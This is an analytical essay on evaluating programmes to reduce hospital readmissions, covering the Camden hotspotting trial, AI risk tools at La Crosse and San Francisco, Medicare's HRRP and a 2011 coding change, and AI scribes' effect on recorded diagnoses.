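The confidence interval allows for a modest benefit but excludes a fall of more than six points, about a tenth of the control group's rate. It therefore excludes the 15% to 45% reductions that earlier trials of similar programmes reported among Medicare patients. A fall of three or four points would still have been worthwhile, but 800 patients were too few to detect it. Camden Coalition's *Healthcare hotspotting* points out that its patients were younger and had more complicated lives than those in most earlier trials, and that the sample was too small to show whether some of them benefited.

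Sample size can't explain every disappointing result in care coordination. In *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients*, Duru, Harwood and colleagues (2025) randomised 93,379 adults across the United States and found no difference over 12 months in hospital admissions, emergency visits or total cost. Their patients had commercial insurance and were offered a different service from Camden's, so the result doesn't settle what happened there, but it makes a large undetected benefit from care coordination seem less likely.

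The trial may have found no benefit because the Camden team couldn't deliver the programme as planned. The team aimed to visit patients at home within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor within seven, but only 28% of patients got both on time. Some had no stable housing or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments.

*The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation using insurance records for the 561 trial patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In the control group, 27.1% saw a clinician at an outpatient office within 14 days of discharge. The programme raised this by 15.3 percentage points, almost entirely through primary care. After six months, the share of patients with at least one visit was still 10.7 points higher. Yet the programme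 had no detectable effect on these patients' readmissions (3.3 points lower, with an interval from 11.1 lower to 4.5 higher) or emergency visits.

So the programme did change the care that patients received, about as much as other programmes that people regard as successful. More than half of the programme group still had no office visit within two weeks, and the records don't cover the quality of the visits, so better delivery might have made a difference. But an appointment doesn't do much for someone who has nowhere to live, and the result fits the explanation Brenner himself gave the *New York Times* when the trial came out: "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially."

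Researchers from the Coalition and the health system Kaiser Permanente looked instead for patients who might have benefited. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) trained a machine-learning model to predict which patients would engage with the programme, using information collected before random assignment. They then applied the model to both groups. This is much better than comparing patients who engaged with patients who didn't, because it compares patients in the two groups who were similarly likely to engage. Among the 156 patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of the programme group returned to hospital within 30 days, against 31.2% of the control group. The 180-day rates were 53.2% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

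This finding calls for caution because the analysis came after the disappointing result, the researchers tried several outcomes and cut-offs, and 156 patients is a small group. They also trained the model to predict engagement using only the programme group. It may therefore have fitted those patients slightly better than the controls, and patients who stayed out of hospital may have found it easier to engage, which would bias the comparison in the programme's favour. In the same data, the programme group's overall 180-day readmission rate was only 1.6 points lower. If the programme really cut the rate by 13 points among the fifth of patients most likely to engage, it must have raised the rate by about one point among the rest. That is possible, but chance seems at least as good an explanation. A new trial limited to patients likely to engage could test this.

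Yang and colleagues also argue that readmission is too narrow a goal. Some people go into hospital often because of circumstances that no care team can fix, but they might still gain from steadier care or better control of a chronic disease. These possible benefits, most of which the trial didn't measure, are a good reason to judge the programme on more than readmissions, although the Coalition helped choose readmission as the main outcome in 2014. The Coalition has since added housing and legal services, according to *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the trial.

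## A before–after study of an AI tool: La Crosse, Wisconsin

Between November 2018 and April 2019, a 142-bed hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, used AI software to identify patients likely to be readmitted. Its readmission rate over those six months was 8.1%, down from 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues compared this drop with the change at three other hospitals and estimated a relative reduction of 25% (*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, 2020).

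This study is much better evidence than a press release. The paper describes the methods, includes comparison hospitals, discusses the study's weaknesses and gives figures detailed enough to check. The software is now old, but hospitals still test newer tools in much the same way.

### A purple dot on the whiteboard

The hospital belongs to the Mayo Clinic Health System, which licensed the software from Jvion. Jvion had trained its model on other clients' data and, by its own account, adjusted it using two years of local records. The model used diagnoses, test results, medicines and insurance claims, as well as social data, some of which it could match only to a patient's postcode. Early each morning it produced a report on every high-risk patient, giving the reasons for the rating and suggestions from a list of 26, such as a referral to a dietician or a plan for monitoring weight.

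Staff put a purple dot beside the patient's name on the ward whiteboard, discussed the suggestions at a daily meeting and decided what to do about them. Discharge planners also reviewed the suggestions with doctors each day. So the programme had human oversight, but the paper doesn't report how often staff followed or overrode the suggestions.

The readmission rates came from administrative records. Romero-Brufau and colleagues left out the software's first two months as a running-in period and didn't count readmissions for chemotherapy, radiotherapy, dialysis, rehabilitation or childbirth. Comparing the same calendar months removes the usual difference between winter and summer, though one winter can still be worse than another.

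### Three sister hospitals

The comparison hospitals were in Eau Claire, Mankato and Red Wing, between 88 and 155 miles away and in the same health system. Their combined readmission rate went from 9.3% to 8.8%, so the difference-in-differences is

$$(8.1 - 11.4) - (8.8 - 9.3) = -2.8 \text{ points}$$

which is 25% of La Crosse's starting rate. The authors also calculated that the hospital had prevented one readmission for every 30 patients, but for that they used the full fall of 3.3 points. With 2.8 points it would be one for every 36.

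La Crosse's readmission rate started two percentage points above that of its sister hospitals, so part of its fall may be regression to the mean. The study also includes a comparison with a longer baseline, from November 2017 to August 2018, when the rate was 10.8%. If the hospital admitted about the same number of patients each month, the rate from May to August 2018 must have been about 9.9%, so readmissions were already lower before the software went live. This may only be because it was summer, or staff may have started to handle discharges differently during the six months they spent preparing for the pilot.

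A switch to a new electronic record system may have affected the readmission figures at the comparison hospitals. Staff received Jvion's reports through a separate website because other sites in the organisation were making this switch, which left few technicians available. The paper doesn't identify those sites. If they included the comparison hospitals, the disruption could have kept readmissions there from falling further, or changed how staff recorded them.

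The significance test also treated the 0.5-point fall at the sister hospitals as exactly what would have happened at La Crosse without the tool, although their rates vary by chance too. The paper doesn't give enough admission counts to redo the test properly, so this is a rough check. If La Crosse had 2,460 admissions in each winter and the other hospitals had admissions in proportion to their beds, allowing for chance in their rates raises the p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.004. The 95% confidence interval is then a fall of between 0.9 and 4.7 points, so the result is still statistically significant.

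A harder problem is that only one hospital used the software. Its 2,460 admissions shared the same managers, wards and local clinics, so anything that changed at the hospital could have affected all of them together. The admissions are good evidence that the rate at La Crosse fell, but they can't be treated as independent evidence of why. If rates at hospitals like these typically move up or down by about a percentage point from one winter to the next for local reasons, the interval in the rough calculation runs from a fall of 5.8 points to a rise of 0.2. Several earlier years of data from all four hospitals would show how often one hospital's rate drifted 2.8 points away from the others with no new software, but the authors compared only two winters.

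### Other projects at the same time

A hospital that buys readmission software is usually worried about readmissions, so it's likely to be trying other ways to reduce them too. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe the pilot as part of larger efforts to improve the value of care. They acknowledge that other improvement projects may have contributed to the fall in readmissions, but they don't list any.

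If a hospital runs another project that its sister hospitals don't share, comparing it with them can't correct for that project's effect, but a comparison group inside the hospital sometimes can. Amarasingham, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Allocating scarce resources in real time to reduce heart failure readmissions*, tested software at a public hospital in Dallas that ranked heart failure patients by risk every day, so that staff could give the most help to those at highest risk. They also followed the hospital's heart attack and pneumonia patients. A hospital-wide project, such as clearer discharge letters, should have lowered readmissions in all three groups, while the software should have affected only heart failure patients. This comparison still couldn't have detected the effect of a second project aimed at heart failure. La Crosse used its software on all the general wards, so its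 closest equivalent to an internal comparison group was the patients whom the software rated as low-risk.

### Figures that don't add up

Among high-risk patients, the readmission rate fell from 43% to 34%. Among low-risk patients, it rose from 5.0% to 6.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. The authors concluded that the high-risk group accounted for the hospital's improvement. But the numbers for the two groups are incompatible with the number for the whole hospital. This matters because the drop among the patients the software had picked out looks like strong support for it.

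The software assessed 2,460 hospital stays during the pilot and rated 611 of them high-risk, leaving 1,849 in the other group. The paper doesn't give the number of readmissions in each group, so the last column below is calculated from the percentages it reports.

| Pilot period | Hospital stays | Readmission rate | Implied readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 611 | 34% | 208 |
| Low-risk | 1,849 | 6.1% | 113 |
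| Both groups added together | 2,460 | 13.0% | 321 |
| Overall rate as published | 2,460 | 8.1% | 199 |

The high-risk patients alone would have had more readmissions than the published rate implies for all patients. The gap is far too large to come from rounding.

The changes in the two risk groups don't add up to the overall change either. A nine-point fall among 611 high-risk stays is 55 fewer readmissions, and a 1.1-point rise among the rest is 20 more, so the net reduction is 35. A 3.3-point fall across all 2,460 stays would be 81 fewer.

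The figures for the year before the pilot are consistent with each other. Readmission rates of 43% for flagged stays and 5.0% for the rest average out to 11.4% if the software would have flagged about 17% of stays. Its accuracy before the pilot implies the same share, since it flagged 65% of the patients who went on to be readmitted and correctly left 89% of the others unflagged. During the pilot it flagged 25%. Taken literally, the subgroup figures therefore imply that the hospital's readmission rate rose from 11.4% to 13.0%. That isn't evidence that the software did harm, because at least one of the published figures must describe a different set of patients from the others.

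The most likely innocent explanation for the mismatch is that the denominators differ. The software covered general care units, while the administrative records may have covered the whole hospital, including groups such as new mothers, who are seldom readmitted. About 2,000 extra admissions with a 2% readmission rate would bring the overall rate down from 13.0% to 8.1%. The overall count may also exclude planned returns that the subgroup counts include. But the headline comparison holds only if both winters were counted in the same way, and it's a little worrying that the general-ward figures fit the overall rate in one winter and not in the other.

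No one seems to have published a correction or letter about the mismatch. A table of admissions and readmissions for each group in each winter would probably clear it up.

Even if the subgroup rates are right, the fall from 43% to 34% is ambiguous, because the readmission rate among flagged patients also measures how accurate the flags are. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that once staff act on a model's predictions, its apparent accuracy can drop because they prevented some of the predicted events. It can also drop because the patients have changed or the model no longer fits them. At La Crosse, flagged patients were readmitted less often than before and unflagged patients slightly more often. This could mean that staff helped the flagged patients and the rest had some bad luck, or that the model had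 become worse at predicting who would be readmitted.

### What the staff made of the software

Suppose the fall was real and the pilot caused it. It still isn't clear which part of the pilot deserves the credit.

Staff told Romero-Brufau and colleagues that many of the software's suggestions were inappropriate or not useful, and that it often made the same ones for very different patients. The researchers came to regard the suggestions as "basically a standard checklist". They thought the software was most useful for ranking patients by risk, because this prompted nurses, doctors and discharge planners to talk about the right people. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the risk prediction from that of the suggestions.

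They can't separate either of those from the meetings. If the benefit came from a team discussing its frailest patients every morning, an experienced nurse's list might have worked just as well. The paper cites research suggesting that LACE, a simple risk score based on things like length of stay and recent emergency visits, adds little to clinical judgement. To find out whether Jvion's model added anything, the hospital could have held the same meetings on every ward, using the model's list on some and a nurse's list on others.

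Nor can the study measure the oversight effect, because the software never made referrals without the staff.

Mayo Clinic paid for both the pilot and the study. It had licensing agreements with Jvion for unrelated technology, but Jvion's only role in the paper was answering questions about the software during peer review. The authors were fairly open about the study's limits and suggested that randomly assigning whole groups of patients in a trial would control better for confounding.

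Six years later, the result is still cited in abbreviated form. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* correctly labels the study as observational and gives its outcome as "Decreasing readmission rates, especially for high-risk subgroups". The subgroup result is the least consistent with the rest of the La Crosse paper.

### Heart failure in San Francisco

Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public hospital that treats patients regardless of insurance, has a longer record. Before 2017, its readmission rate was high enough to put $1.2 million a year in performance funding at risk. The hospital focused on heart failure because it accounted for more than 40% of unplanned readmissions.

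It began with a paper checklist for discharging heart failure patients and a specialist team for those at highest risk. Later it moved the checklist into the electronic record, where the software recommended treatments, prompted doctors to book follow-up visits and could suggest a referral for addiction care. It also added an AI model from Epic, its record-system supplier, to predict readmissions. High-risk patients got priority for the heart failure clinic, and the specialist team used a dashboard of the predictions to choose which patients to discuss at its monthly meeting.

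According to *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025), the readmission rate for heart failure fell from 27.9% before the programme to 23.9% afterwards. The analysis is an interrupted time series, which compares the trend after a change with the trend before it. It covers more than seven years, adjusts for age, sex and other illnesses, and includes five other public hospitals in California. After the programme began, the odds of readmission in San Francisco fell by about 9% a year relative to the other hospitals (95% confidence interval 2% to 16%).

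With so many time points, a single unusual winter could distort the results much less than at La Crosse. But San Francisco started with the highest rate of the six hospitals, and its rate had, if anything, been rising. The authors say they can't entirely rule out regression to the mean.

Simultaneous projects are an even bigger problem here because the programme itself combined AI with standardised care. The authors can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement, and they advise hospitals with little money to adopt simpler automated checklists before AI. The dates also suggest that the AI wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. The hospital met its funding targets every year from 2018 to 2023, which preserved $7.2 million. But Lucas Zier, the cardiologist who led the project, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* (2025)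 that the hospital installed Epic's system in 2019, so Epic's model presumably had no part in meeting the 2018 target.

The drop in readmissions reported in the interview is larger than the one in the journal. Zier told Healthcare Innovation that the readmission rate had gone from about 34% at its peak to about 19% at its lowest. This 15-point drop is nearly four times the difference between the two period averages. Any rate that varies from month to month will show a large drop between its worst month and a later best one, even if the average hasn't changed.

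Zier also said that deaths among heart failure patients had fallen significantly compared with the other five hospitals. In the journal, the authors report an 18% lower risk of death than in the three years before the programme (95% confidence interval 1% to 32%), but they had no data on deaths at the other hospitals, so this is only a before–after comparison. The lower risk is still reassuring, because a hospital can reduce readmissions by turning away people who need to come back, which might increase deaths. Zier granted that only a randomised trial could make him completely sure, but he felt able to "confidently conclude that it was the effect of the tool".

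The team has since begun to test an outpatient version of the programme more rigorously. Gasga, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing a Predictive Model to Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, report that it was being introduced through a randomised stepped-wedge trial whose outcomes include readmissions and deaths. The trial should give a fair estimate of what the outpatient tool adds, but it can't settle what happened on the wards between 2018 and 2023.

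### How common these designs are

Other hospitals have reported similar results. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes a smartphone app that scored patients with chronic lung disease. Before the app, 73 of 847 admissions led to a readmission (8.6%), and afterwards 111 of 1,778 did (6.2%). The paper includes these counts, so readers can check the percentages and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the fall, which is about 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. But the second period lasted until July 2020, so it included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals.

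No recent review seems to give the percentage of clinical AI evaluations that use this design. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, says only that "many" use either this design or an interrupted time series. Recent reviews that do count designs tend to exclude the weakest studies before counting.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) covers nine evaluations of AI tools in live use, six of them randomised. The review excluded before–after studies that had neither a concurrent comparison nor a statistical model of what would otherwise have happened, so this proportion probably overstates how common randomisation is. Four of the nine evaluations reported fewer deaths, and three of those four were not randomised. None of the nine tools was designed to prevent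 readmissions.

Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues also excluded uncontrolled before–after studies from *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026). They found ten evaluations of machine-learning tools relevant to nursing, and only four assigned people or wards at random. One of the other six shows how much a comparison group can matter. A Canadian hospital introduced an alert for patients who were getting worse, and the before–after results looked good. But when the researchers compared them with the change on wards without the alert, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

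Most AI products never have even a before–after study of their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that 2.5% of the devices had a registered prospective trial and that three had a study measuring outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This count excludes many readmission scores, because hospitals often get them as part of their record software, without clearance as a medical device.

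Some researchers defend looser methods because they consider trials too slow. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that a conventional trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They recommend that hospitals keep tracking patients' outcomes after introducing a tool, but note that tracking can't show whether the tool caused any change, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the tool. To find out, they want faster and more flexible trials.

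The worry about speed is reasonable, but it also applies to before–after studies. San Francisco replaced its Epic model with one of its own in August 2024, seven months before the journal published the results.

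## National data I: how a change in record-keeping looked like better care

The La Crosse study covered 2,460 stays at one hospital. Medicare's national claims cover millions of stays at thousands of hospitals, so chance and local events hardly affect the overall results. But any comparison that adjusts for how ill patients were depends on what hospitals record about them. Around January 2011, Medicare's billing form got longer, and researchers later mistook part of the effect for better care. The episode didn't involve AI, but AI tools may now be changing medical records in a similar way.

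### The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program

The programme, usually called the HRRP, follows a 2008 recommendation by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) gives the history. Medicare began publishing hospitals' readmission rates in 2009, Congress created the HRRP through the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, and penalties started in October 2012. At first they covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and could take up to 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatients. The maximum rose to 2% in 2013 and 3% in 2014. Medicare later added chronic lung disease, hip and knee replacement, and heart bypass surgery.

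Each year's penalty depends on three earlier years of data. The first penalties used discharges from July 2008 to June 2011, and more than half of that period came before the law existed. MedPAC calculated in 2018 that the penalty for one excess readmission was almost five times the cost of the original stay for heart failure, and over 20 times for a hip or knee replacement.

Early results looked excellent. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) analysed claims from 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007 and 2015, the readmission rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the three targeted conditions, and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. The timing also fitted the program. For targeted conditions, the rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year before the law passed, about 1.2 points a year from then until the penalties began, and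 less than 0.1 points a year after that. MedPAC also cites a study in which rates fell faster at hospitals facing penalties than at critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and exempt from the penalties.

So risk-adjusted readmission rates had fallen most where readmissions could cost a hospital money, and fastest just after hospitals learned about the penalties. But the risk adjustment was changing at the same time, which cast doubt on the otherwise reasonable conclusion that the penalties had worked.

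### How more diagnoses lower an adjusted rate

Risk adjustment is meant to be fair to hospitals with very ill patients. A statistical model predicts each patient's chance of readmission from age, sex and recorded illnesses. The adjusted rate is then

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{average rate} \times \frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{predicted rate}}$$

where the average covers all the patients in the study over the whole period. The fraction is the observed-to-expected ratio. If the average is 20%, and a hospital with unusually frail patients has both an observed and a predicted rate of 24%, its adjusted rate is 20%. It has done as well as an average hospital would have done with the same patients.

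Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 return within 30 days, as the model predicts. The next year it treats 1,000 equally ill patients, and again 200 return. But the staff have started recording illnesses they used to leave out, such as diabetes or mild kidney disease, so the model now predicts that 220 will return.

$$20\% \times \frac{20}{20} = 20.0\% \qquad\qquad 20\% \times \frac{20}{22} = 18.2\%$$

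The raw rate is still 20% and no patient has fared better, but the adjusted rate has fallen by 1.8 points, which looks like 18 avoided readmissions.

This mistake affects comparisons over time more than it affects the penalties. Medicare penalises hospitals for doing worse than the national average over the same three years, so if every hospital recorded more illness to the same degree, none would gain much advantage. A researcher who applied one model to the whole decade would still see an apparent national improvement.

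### From nine diagnoses to 25

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that something very similar had happened. Until about January 2011, a hospital could list at most nine or ten diagnoses on an electronic claim, with the tenth reserved for the external cause of an injury. The new claim format had room for 25.

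Before the change, many claims had no room for more diagnoses. In November 2010, 81% of hospital admissions had nine or ten diagnoses listed. In January 2011, only 15% did, and 70% had eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed.

To measure the effect on readmission rates, Ody and colleagues took about seven million index admissions for the three targeted conditions, from 2007 to 2014, and calculated two risk scores for each patient. One used every diagnosis on the patient's claims from the previous twelve months. The other ignored everything after the ninth diagnosis on each claim, as if the form had never changed. The readmission rates adjusted with each score were practically identical until December 2010 and diverged after that.

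| Yearly change in the adjusted rate (points) | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Between the law and the penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| After penalties began (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Extra yearly decline between the law and the penalties | −1.04 | −0.54 |

After the law passed, the decline in readmission rates sped up by 1.04 points a year when all diagnoses were counted, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, when only nine were. Over the 30 months before penalties began, that adds up to an extra fall of 2.6 points with all diagnoses and 1.35 with nine.

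Dropping the later diagnoses is only a fair correction if hospitals had been listing the important ones first. Ody and colleagues checked this and found that the diagnoses that raised a patient's risk score most did tend to come early, both before and after the change. In a later commentary, Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, describe a test by another team, Tsugawa and colleagues, who tracked five common chronic conditions across the change. When they used all the diagnoses, patients suddenly seemed sicker. When they picked eight at random from each claim, patients suddenly seemed healthier, because important diagnoses dropped out by chance. Using the first eight worked best. (Ody and Cutler are judging their own method here, but the reasoning is easy to follow.)

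### Gaming, or just a longer form?

The HRRP gave hospitals a reason to make their patients look sicker, and recorded illness rose soon after it passed. *Hospital readmission reduction*, a University of Michigan press release about a study of 6.3 million admissions by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports that secondary diagnoses (those listed in addition to the main reason for the stay) rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the HRRP and by 20% at exempt hospitals. The researchers attributed 63% of the reported fall in readmissions to changes in coding, but said it was hard to know how much of this was gaming. One of them, Andrew Ryan, pointed out that hospitals might have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme rather than too many after it.

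Ody and colleagues favour the explanation that the longer claim form led hospitals to record more diagnoses. The extra diagnoses appeared within two months and almost entirely on claims that had previously been full, which would be strange if hospitals had been padding their claims to escape penalties. Padding would also have been an awkward way to escape them, because the HRRP's risk score uses claims from the year before the index admission and leaves out many diagnoses recorded only during that admission. A hospital would have had to exaggerate people's illnesses before it knew which of them would later come in with heart failure. Ody and colleagues attribute the gap between 39% and 20% to differences between patients. Those with the targeted conditions at the larger hospitals had more illnesses to begin with, so a longer form made more difference to their claims.

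*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) covers 48 million discharges and offers some evidence on each side. The number of recorded conditions per patient jumped by about 18% on 1 January 2011. Patients' ages didn't jump then, and the increase in recorded conditions was nearly the same for targeted diagnoses (17.7%) as for others (17.9%). A new form would produce that pattern even if no one was worried about penalties.

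But the government was also paying hospitals to adopt electronic records. After a hospital qualified for those payments, the number of recorded conditions rose by about 0.2 per patient for targeted diagnoses and fell slightly for the rest. Better software should have helped staff record everybody's illnesses, so the difference looks more like a response to the HRRP. Sukul and colleagues suggest that the programme may have motivated hospitals to record more conditions. However, the weights Medicare uses to set the payment for each stay fell slightly for targeted diagnoses, and they should probably have risen if hospitals were exaggerating illness for money.

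The longer form explains the sudden jump better than gaming does, though some hospitals may well have been gaming the system too. The patients probably hadn't changed much. Sukul and colleagues tested how often a model gave a patient who was later readmitted a higher risk than one who wasn't. It did so 64.7% of the time before the form changed and 65.1% afterwards, so the additional diagnoses barely improved its predictions of who would come back.

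### Points against per cent

Even with corrected coding, a comparison between targeted and other conditions can give different results depending on whether changes are measured in percentage points or in per cent. Suppose a penalty programme does nothing, but better medicines prevent a tenth of all readmissions. The readmission rate then falls from 20% to 18% for targeted conditions and from 10% to 9% for the others. Difference-in-differences would show a one-point benefit from the programme if calculated in percentage points, but no benefit if calculated in per cent.

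The same calculation works on the rates that Zuckerman and colleagues published. Readmission rates fell by 3.7 percentage points for targeted conditions and 2.2 for other conditions, a difference of 1.5 points. In relative terms, they fell by 17% and 14%. If the rate for targeted conditions had fallen by 14% too, it would have ended at 18.4% instead of 17.8%, which leaves only 0.6 points to credit to the programme.

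Researchers usually make the relative comparison by taking logarithms before subtracting:

$$(\ln B_2 - \ln B_1) - (\ln A_2 - \ln A_1)$$

With these four rates, the result is about −0.034, or roughly 3% fewer readmissions than the comparison group would suggest.

Ody and colleagues did both calculations using the nine-diagnosis rates. Over the 30 months, targeted conditions improved by a statistically significant 0.54 points more than other conditions at the same hospitals. On the relative scale, the extra improvement was 1.2%, equivalent to about a quarter of a point, and was not significant. Neither scale showed a significant extra improvement compared with the exempt hospitals.

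Percentage points make sense if outside influences remove the same number of readmissions per hundred patients in each group, and per cent makes sense if they remove the same proportion. Ody and colleagues found that conditions with higher starting rates generally had larger percentage-point declines, which supports using per cent here. An evaluator who compares high-risk patients targeted by an AI programme with low-risk patients faces the same choice, because the starting rates can differ several times over.

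The programme may also have affected these comparison groups, since a hospital that improves its discharge letters to avoid a heart failure penalty will probably improve them for all its patients. Ody and colleagues therefore say the HRRP may have either had no effect on readmissions or reduced them throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

### What survives the correction

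The extra fall of 1.35 points remains after the coding correction, and it would be a substantial achievement if the HRRP caused it. But it is measured against the earlier trend, so anything else that changed American hospitals between 2010 and 2012 could have contributed. For example, Congress was funding separate programmes to help hospitals with discharge and follow-up.

MedPAC thought the programme deserved part of the credit. One of its arguments uses raw readmission rates, which aren't adjusted for risk and so can't fall because of a longer billing form. From 2010 to 2016, these rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, against an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. Higher starting rates don't seem to explain the gap. Even the pneumonia fall was about 2.4 times the average for other conditions, while the starting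 rate for targeted conditions in Zuckerman and colleagues' data was only about 1.4 times as high. But unlike the estimates by Ody and colleagues, these raw falls don't subtract each group's existing trend.

Raw rates can also mislead, because they don't adjust for changes in who is admitted to hospital. Heart failure admissions per person fell by 14% over those years as doctors treated milder cases outside hospital. The remaining inpatients were probably sicker, which would have pushed the raw readmission rate up. MedPAC therefore believes that some of the increase in recorded illness was real, and if it's right, discarding the later diagnoses could overcorrect.

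In June 2018, before Ody and colleagues published, the commission concluded that the HRRP, which it had recommended, had "largely been successful". It said that lower readmissions were saving Medicare about $1.5 billion a year by 2016, without a material increase in deaths or in other kinds of return visits to hospital.

Researchers have ruled out at least one other coding explanation. Hospitals can change a patient's main diagnosis, for example from pneumonia to sepsis, which moves some of the sickest people out of the pneumonia figures. *Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction program* (2019) tested this by counting both groups together. Between the law's passage and the start of the penalties, the readmission rate fell by 1.28 points a year with both groups counted and by 1.07 with pneumonia alone, so relabelling didn't create the decline. The test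 didn't address the extra secondary diagnoses.

By late 2019 the estimates had moved closer together. Joshi and colleagues, in a study discussed by Ody and Cutler, examined whether penalised hospitals improved more than others. These hospitals had been selected because of bad years, like the patients in Camden. When the researchers tested a placebo programme, dated three years before the real one, hospitals with high rates appeared to respond to it as well. Regression to the mean explained between 74% and 86% of the penalised hospitals' greater improvement, leaving about 0.35 percentage points. Another economist, Gupta, used a different method and estimated about one percentage point. Ody and Cutler concluded that the HRRP probably had a small beneficial effect, between one avoided readmission per 300 admissions and one per 100. This conclusion is more favourable than that of the paper they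 had published with three colleagues a few months earlier, and it seems about right.

### AI scribes and fuller records

The 2011 change happened almost overnight and affected everyone. AI tools could have the same effect more slowly and unevenly. An AI scribe drafts the note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Coding software uses the record to suggest diagnoses for the bill, usually for a human coder to review. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

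Some early figures suggest that AI scribes lead to more recorded diagnoses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology, a cancer practice, where diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with the scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses of a type used in Medicare's risk adjustment rose by 14% per visit, though this figure comes from the blog of the company that sells the scribe. In Healthcare Innovation's interview *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, an analyst reports that coding intensity, meaning how complex the billed care appears, rose at all six health systems in her team's study after they announced plans to use AI scribes. She calls this a "broad signal".

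AI scribes aren't associated with more coding of every diagnosis. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, 9% of visits with an AI scribe had a depression code, compared with 12% with a remote human scribe and 11% to 12% with no scribe.

In hospitals, the evidence comes mainly from insurers, who pay the bills. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* estimates that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that about a fifth of the rise came from more intensive coding without more care. A follow-up put the added cost at $942 million through 2025, according to Emerson's *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add...* (2026) attributes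 about 70% of that to secondary diagnoses and quotes the association as saying that such diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value. The association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* gives the example of anaemia after childbirth, where the hospitals with the fastest growth in diagnoses did not show matching growth in treatment.

None of this establishes that AI was responsible. Digital Health Insights points out that the association's research on maternity care doesn't identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals were using. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and says that patients really are sicker. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, argues that AI often finds conditions already in the record that hospitals had failed to code.

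Stack may well be right, but a comparison with the year before would still be unreliable. True diagnoses that nobody used to write down raise the predicted readmission rate just as false ones do. Human oversight of the AI is therefore a weak protection. Dai and colleagues sensibly want doctors to review each diagnosis actively instead of accepting drafts automatically. But a careful reviewer would remove the false diagnoses and approve the true ones, so the predicted rate would still go up.

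The 2011 episode suggests how large the effect might be. Recorded conditions jumped by about 18%, and the longer form accounted for about 1.25 points of the apparent fall in readmissions, or 6% of a rate of around 20%. At the same ratio, a 14% rise in recorded diagnoses would lower an adjusted rate by between 4% and 5%. A hospital with a 12% readmission rate would appear to improve by about half a point, which is as much as the AI programme achieved in the first section's invented hospital. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different kinds of record, and writing down the same illness at five visits instead of one doesn't raise a patient's risk score five times. AI scribes work mostly in outpatient clinics, but they can still affect the calculation because Medicare's readmission score includes outpatient claims from the previous year.

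A change in record-keeping could also have affected the evaluation of the San Francisco heart failure programme. The analysis adjusted for patients' other illnesses over more than seven years, during which the hospital installed a new electronic record system. If staff recorded more illness in the new system, that could explain some of the improvement relative to the five comparison hospitals, unless those hospitals went through the same change.

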